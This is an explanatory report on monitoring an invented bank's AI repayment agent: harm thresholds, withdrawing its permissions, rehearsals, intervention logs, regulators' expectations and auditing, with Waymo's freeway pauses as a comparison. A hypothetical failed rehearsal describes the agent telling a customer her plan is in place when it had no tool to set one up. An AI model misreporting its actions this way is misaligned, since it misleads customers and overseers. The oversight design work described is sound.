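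Each of the 30 customers gets a new plan based on what they can pay. One of the two customers who had paid an instalment also missed her rent, and the landlord charged her £25. The bank pays that fee and £100 for her distress. It doesn't wait for her to complain, because she may blame herself for the missed rent.

Without the overnight check, the bank might not have learned of the fault until customers missed their second instalments. By then, 4,000 plans would have been set up, and at the same rate about 1,600 of them would have been unaffordable.

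### What must pass before restart

Returning to prompt 41 removes the immediate cause, but the bank still has to explain how one untested sentence reached every customer. The engineers treated the new sentence as a change of wording, so nobody reopened the risk assessment. The European Commission's trading rules require a person designated by senior management to review any material change before it is made. The bank needs the same rule and should count every prompt change as material.

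The repayment permission should stay off until these tests pass:

- The payment software refuses a plan unless the record contains the customer's answer about other debts. This works whatever the prompt contains.
- The agent asks about other debts in all of 300 simulated conversations, ten for each of the 30 harmed customers.
- The check, with a new question about whether the agent asked, flags at least 27 of the 30 original conversations.
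- The scripted cases for refunds and payment dates still pass, because a repair to one task can break another.
- For one week, the agent proposes plans to real customers, a clerk calls each customer before approving the plan, and no more than 28 of 500 proposals turn out to be unaffordable.

An agent at its usual rate of 4% would pass the last test about 97% of the time, while an agent at 8% would pass only about 3% of the time. Running the agent silently beside staff would be cheaper but could miss this fault, because the clerk would ask about other debts and the agent would read the answer without having to ask.

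The director for customers in arrears, rather than the engineer who wrote prompt 42, then decides whether to restore the permission.

### Waymo's two freeway pauses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has had to stop using freeways twice in 2026. In April its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix only. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day (*Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries*, 2026).

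Limiting a system to some places or customers makes sense if the cause is local. In Phoenix the cars had failed to recognise signs, while in the Bay Area the software reportedly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Fixing the Phoenix fault might therefore not have prevented the later incidents, even if the fix had been ready in time.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in stages from 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). This followed software updates that Gizmodo reports were meant to improve performance around construction. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, one of its cars tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

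California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets, and the company reported no collisions or injuries in the California incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

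Rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) allow the agency to restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather without banning the cars entirely. Such an order is much like withdrawing one of an AI agent's permissions.

Even this limited restriction may make some riders less safe if they switch to human-driven cars. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though that may not hold on freeways. The figure is also an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about closed lanes with workers in them, which is what concerned the DMV.

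The summer's updates may have made the failure rarer, even though it happened again in November. But the November incidents make a second assurance from the company less persuasive. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timeline. Even after 300 closures in a row without a mistake, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

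### Rehearsing the interventions

The bank can't know that its switch works until someone has used it. The European Commission requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, and to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. Firms must also check that their controls can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. For the bank's repayment plans, testing at twice the normal volume would not be enough, because requests triple in January.

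The simplest rehearsal is to phone the duty manager at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Next, the bank can withdraw the repayment permission for half an hour on a working day, with clerks standing by. Only about four customers would ask for a plan in that time. Engineers should also practise restoring the previous prompt and run the scripted cases on it, since that prompt may no longer match the current tools.

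In a full rehearsal, staff plant a fault by adding ten unaffordable plans on test accounts to the day's conversations. They don't warn the duty manager, and they time each step until the agent loses the permission. They set the pass marks beforehand. For example, the manager must answer within ten minutes, the agent must stop setting up plans within a minute of the order, and every customer whose conversation was interrupted must get a call that day.

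In a failed rehearsal, the alarm might go to a manager who left in June. The deputy answers after 25 minutes but doesn't have access to the switch. When someone withdraws the tool, it disappears from new conversations but stays available in about 50 open ones. In one of those, the agent sets up another plan. In a new conversation, the agent doesn't have the tool but still tells the customer that her plan is in place. The bank should then have a clerk approve every plan until it has fixed these faults and passed a repeat rehearsal.

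A rehearsal can also cause a real incident. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The bank should therefore mark its test accounts so that the payment software does not move real money for them, and have a second person confirm after each rehearsal that everything is back to normal.

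Knight responded by changing the system involved and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC found that Knight did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems, and the much larger loss followed ten months later. Correcting only the duty manager's phone number after the failed rehearsal would be an equally narrow response. The bank should also find out which other contact lists and access rights nobody updates when someone leaves.

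## Written thresholds, accountability and what regulators ask to see

The duty manager could withdraw the repayment permission at 08:00 because the bank had already decided that eight confirmed cases in a day were too many. A year later, an auditor or a new director may ask why the bank chose eight, and it will have to guess unless someone wrote down the reason at the time.

### The threshold record

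A threshold record describes one threshold on one page. This is the invented bank's record for repayment plans, as it stands in late December:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Plans set up in the past day that a person confirms the customer cannot afford |
| Data source | The overnight check on every repayment conversation. The duty manager reads each flagged one beside the customer's account |
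| Level | 8 a day, or 16 a day in January and February |
| Reason for the level | The normal count is 2.3 a day, so chance alone would produce 8 about once in 13 months. With the cases the check misses, 8 means about 10 unaffordable plans out of 71, or 14%. The director accepts no more than 10% |
| Link to consumer harm | The customer falls behind on rent or bills, and her credit record gets worse |
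| Intervention | Withdraw the agent's permission to set up plans. Clerks phone customers the same day |
| Owner | Director for customers in arrears. Any duty manager can order the withdrawal |
| Time allowed | Two hours from the overnight results to a decision, then one minute to withdraw the permission |
| Known gaps | If harm doubles, the alarm takes 11 days on average. The check misses debts that the customer never mentioned |
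| Next review | 1 March, or before any change to the model, prompt, tools or check |
| Change history | 1 September: 12, based on tests. 6 October: 8, after five weeks of live data. 14 December: 16 for January and February |

The bank can use the written reason for a level to tell when the level needs to change. In January, when requests triple to about 214 a day, an agent performing as usual would produce about seven confirmed cases a day. It would reach the current level of eight on 38% of days, and the bank would repeatedly withdraw the agent's permission even though its performance had not worsened. A level of sixteen confirmed cases would correspond to about 20 unaffordable plans out of 214, or 9%, which is close to the director's limit. The overall tolerance of 200 harmed customers a week would stay the same.

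Writing down the gaps is also useful. During those 11 days, about 30 extra customers would get a plan they can't afford. A second record, with a threshold of 26 confirmed cases a week, would catch a doubling in its first full week 88% of the time and raise a false alarm about once every year and a half.

### The intervention log

The bank also needs a log of what happened each time someone acted. This is the entry for the fault in prompt 42, which stopped the agent from asking about other debts:

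| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Nine confirmed cases by 08:00 on 4 November, against a level of eight |
| Action | The duty manager withdrew the permission within a minute, and clerks took over |
| Customers affected | 75 with plans, 18 who left without one, and about 520 with new payment dates |
| Cause | One untested sentence in the prompt |
| Put right | New plans for 30 customers, and £125 to one of them. Instalments still paused for five whom clerks could not reach |
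| Remedy | The payment software refuses any plan without an answer about other debts. Every prompt change now needs a formal review |
| Expected result | No more than 5.6% of new plans unaffordable |
| Early result | The agent resumed on 23 November and set up 2,000 plans in four weeks. Clerks phoned 400 of those customers at random, and 15 (3.75%) could not afford their plan |
| Late result | Customers missed the second instalment on 7.0% of these plans, and on 6.5% of those that clerks had set up during the suspension |
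| Harm from the intervention | 41 of about 1,360 customers paid a late fee while waiting for a clerk. The bank refunded them |
| Closed | 22 February, by the director for customers in arrears |

Under prompt 42, 30 of the 70 customers whom clerks reached could not afford their plan, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the bank met its 5.6% target, because 15 cases in 400 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 6%. The small difference in missed instalments could easily be due to chance.

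The entry stayed open for more than three months because the late result took that long to arrive. If the bank had closed it on 4 November with the words "prompt restored, staff reminded", the log would show only that someone had acted.

### What the FCA found in July 2026

For its July review of outcomes monitoring, the FCA read firms' board reports and their answers to information requests, and surveyed 56 firms. Few of the review's examples involve AI.

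Many firms had set thresholds without clearly explaining how those thresholds indicated good or poor outcomes. The firm that could not consistently explain its pass rate for file reviews had the same trouble with its thresholds for complaints, client retention and engagement with mortgage reviews. High retention, for example, may mean that customers are satisfied or that leaving is difficult.

Some firms relied on signs of harm that appeared late. Others had no complete record linking an issue to the action taken and its result. One firm reported that it monitored changes to its onboarding and the clarity of its payment instructions, but it could not consistently show what information it had considered, where anyone had challenged that information, what it had decided or how it had assessed the effect.

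Another firm had a confusing live chat service that made customers get in touch repeatedly. It agreed to set clearer expectations, train staff, and improve how they passed on difficult cases. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between staff and did not always resolve complex problems the first time. The firm might still have completed every action on its list, which is why the bank's log has separate rows for the remedy and its results.

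In the better examples, firms changed something and then measured the result. After complaints about posting identity documents, one firm piloted a new way of verifying customers and saw pass rates rise by 5% for money-laundering checks and 20% for bank verification. Another firm looked at the people it had rejected for high-risk products, found that some sales channels were sending many applicants with too little income or savings, and ended two paid partnerships.

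One firm based its targets on past performance, reviewed them at least once a year and sometimes set them above its previous results. The FCA praised this practice, but that does not mean every firm must review its targets yearly. A year would be too long between reviews of the bank's repayment threshold, because January alone would make the threshold useless.

Some firms kept every action in a single tracker with a named owner, a target date and a status. The FCA was less impressed by boards that mostly reviewed and approved reports without challenging them. In the bank's case, a director might ask why 41 people paid a late fee during the suspension and whether clerks could have called them sooner.

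The review is good evidence of what the regulator looks for, but weaker evidence of which methods reduce harm. The FCA mostly writes "some firms" or "many firms" without giving counts, and it relied heavily on documents and answers from the firms.

### The FCA's 2026 guidance on AI and agents

In July the FCA also received recommendations from the Mills Review, which it had launched in January to consider the future of AI in retail finance. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, reports that the review recommends moving from checking a model at launch towards live monitoring for drift, degradation and outliers. The Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers stay as they are, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

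According to a September web page on AI and cyber resilience, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the environment, controls and processes around a model make its output safe and reliable. The page introduced no new rules or expectations.

The FCA's main paper on AI followed on 19 October. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the paper focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

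A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement. We should discount the lawyers' prediction somewhat because they sell advice on such matters, but the number of firms suggests that the problems are common.

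On 24 November, the FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The bank's agent moves money whenever it issues a refund.

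A firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy its system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks need, both in real time and under stress. The bank already has documents that could serve as evidence:

| What the firm must understand | What the bank could show |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Every tool the agent can call, its limit, and which actions need a clerk's approval |
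| Risks | The risk table, with estimated and actual numbers of harmed customers |
| Controls in real time | The threshold records, and how long the last withdrawal took |
| Controls under stress | Results of a rehearsal with three times the usual requests for plans and the model supplier offline |

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. If a customer's agent asks the bank to move a payment date, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should record these conversations separately because its checks look for signs that a customer is confused or distressed, and an agent writing on the customer's behalf may show none.

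### Who answers for the agent

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people in UK financial firms responsible for particular areas of the business. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred if it can show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to an Aveni article on the regime.

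Nobody could reasonably expect the director for customers in arrears to read 500 repayment conversations a week. PA Consulting makes the same point about senior managers and agents, and recommends a central owner for AI standards, testing and audit. It also warns against letting accountability pass from business managers to the technology department.

The director can approve a level, understand why it was chosen, make sure that someone will act on it, and ask afterwards whether the action worked. The threshold record and the log are evidence of those steps, but they could also be evidence against the director, for example if the log showed three alarms with no response.

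According to Albu, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the AI system. The FCA consulted around 140 firms in 2025 and said that judging whether a supplier's AI activities fit their own approach to risk was a "challenge" for them (MLex (2026), *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*). In its October paper, the FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon (2026), *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

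A bank that buys its agent should therefore have a contract that gives it the full record of every tool call, notice before the supplier changes the model or the prompt, and permission to run its own tests. It should also control the agent's permissions from its own payment software, so that it can withdraw one when the supplier's support line is closed.

The bank also cannot excuse a bad outcome by saying that nobody can explain the model's decision. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists decisions that a firm cannot explain to customers or supervisors among the enforcement risks, and describes the FCA's view that a lack of explainability does not excuse breaking the rules. The bank may never know why the model misread one sentence about a loan, but it can explain what it did for the customer and what its software checked.

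### Europe, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for monitoring a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the company that deploys it. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

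Most of the bank's conversations would probably fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, which could cover some decisions about repayment plans, but it doesn't include refunds of late fees. Even for a high-risk system, a financial institution can meet the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

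The Act also defines a serious incident more narrowly than the bank defines serious harm. Its definition covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Thirty unaffordable repayment plans might not qualify unless the agent had discriminated against a protected group. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days.

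These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The communications agency TEAM LEWIS notes that parts of the Act had to be paused before they took effect. A bank with EU customers should confirm the current dates before relying on those given here.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. It fits the bank's agent more closely than the AI Act does because it was written for systems that act through tools. However, because it is voluntary, a customer cannot rely on it to get her money back.

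The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, planned to finalise its AI practices in October 2026. The law firm Freshfields describes a consultation draft that includes kill switches and a way for people to contest an AI system's output or seek redress. For agents, the draft adds individual identifiers, human approval before an agent interacts with external systems, and controls on transactions, particularly those involving customers' money. The Board cannot bind firms, but national regulators may adopt its ideas.

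The right to contest a decision could also improve the bank's monitoring. If staff overturn 5% of contested refund refusals one month and 20% the next, something has probably changed. But contested decisions, like complaints, leave out customers who were wrongly refused and believe the refusal was correct.

### Should regulators set the numbers?

None of these regimes specifies what share of the bank's customers an agent may harm. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, argues that detailed rules are getting harder to write while the technology changes so quickly. TEAM LEWIS cites the paused parts of the AI Act as an example.

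A fixed harm rate would also be easy to meet without helping anyone. Suppose the FCA banned any agent that harmed more than 0.4% of its customers, and another bank's agent harmed 400 people in 50,000 conversations, or 0.8%. That bank could bring the rate down to 0.4% by letting the agent answer another 50,000 questions about opening hours, but the same 400 people would still have been harmed. It could also raise the amount of money a customer must lose before the loss counts as serious.

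The case for prescribing numbers is that a firm that chooses its own threshold also sets the standard it is judged by. A competitor can tolerate twice as much harm, spend less on reviewers, and still describe its threshold as a reasoned judgement, and customers can't compare the two. Firms also complain about the lack of clarity. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the October paper reveals little about what the regulator expects, and Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with different legal tools.

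Some members of TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, would like the FCA to publish non-binding examples based on specific scenarios, while others want any further clarification to address clearly defined problems for which there is evidence. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the FCA is already turning its principles into practical expectations, including evidence that controls work.

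Numerical requirements seem most useful where every firm would measure the same thing, as with the EU's five-second alerts for trading algorithms. A regulator could similarly set a maximum time for withdrawing an agent's permission, require a rehearsal every six months, or make every bank report when a stranger gains access to an account. An acceptable rate of "serious harm" is harder to set because firms would first have to define harm in the same way and measure it equally well. Otherwise, a bank that was worse at detecting harm would report less of it.

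Until then, a regulator could require firms to disclose their definitions, levels and reasons in a common format. It could then ask why one bank allows 10% of repayment plans to be unaffordable and another only 5%.

### How an auditor can tell working monitoring from paperwork

An auditor should start from customers, because even a complete action tracker can't show how many of them received what they were due. At the bank, the auditor could pick 60 of the past year's confirmed harmful conversations at random and check the payment records for the money or new plan each customer should have received. If all 60 received it, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such customers went without.

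The bank already knew about those 60 customers, so the auditor should also take some upheld complaints and look for the original conversations. If the check flagged none of them and nobody asked why, the bank is not learning from its misses. The auditor can then recalculate one week's count from the raw logs and compare it with the figure reported to the board.

Too few alarms can be as suspicious as too many. The repayment threshold should go off by chance about once every 13 months. If the bank has four independent thresholds like it, the chance of a year without any alarm is only about 3%, even if the agent works normally. This could mean that the agent has improved, or that the alarms go to a mailbox nobody reads. The auditor can find out which with an unannounced rehearsal.

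The change history deserves a close look. Raising the level to 16 in December makes sense if the reason is January's extra requests and the director approved it beforehand. The same change made the morning after a count of nine would look like an attempt to avoid an intervention, even with a good written reason.

The most useful people to interview are those who would have to act. The auditor could ask the duty manager on a Sunday what happens at eight confirmed cases, and ask to see the switch. Board minutes can show whether anyone ever rejected a proposed level, delayed a restart or asked for evidence that a remedy had worked. Twelve months of minutes that only note each report would match what the FCA criticised in July.

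The auditor has to be independent of both the people who run the agent and those who set its thresholds, and shouldn't use the agent's underlying model to read the logs. Regulators may soon do some of this work themselves. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA intends to use AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner. A supervisor with such tools could ask for the bank's intervention log and the data behind it instead of a summary for the board.

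All these tests use the bank's definition of harm, so an audit could find that everything worked even if that definition left out most of the harm. The auditor should also read a random sample of the conversations that the bank classed as harmless, and ask whether the customers would agree.
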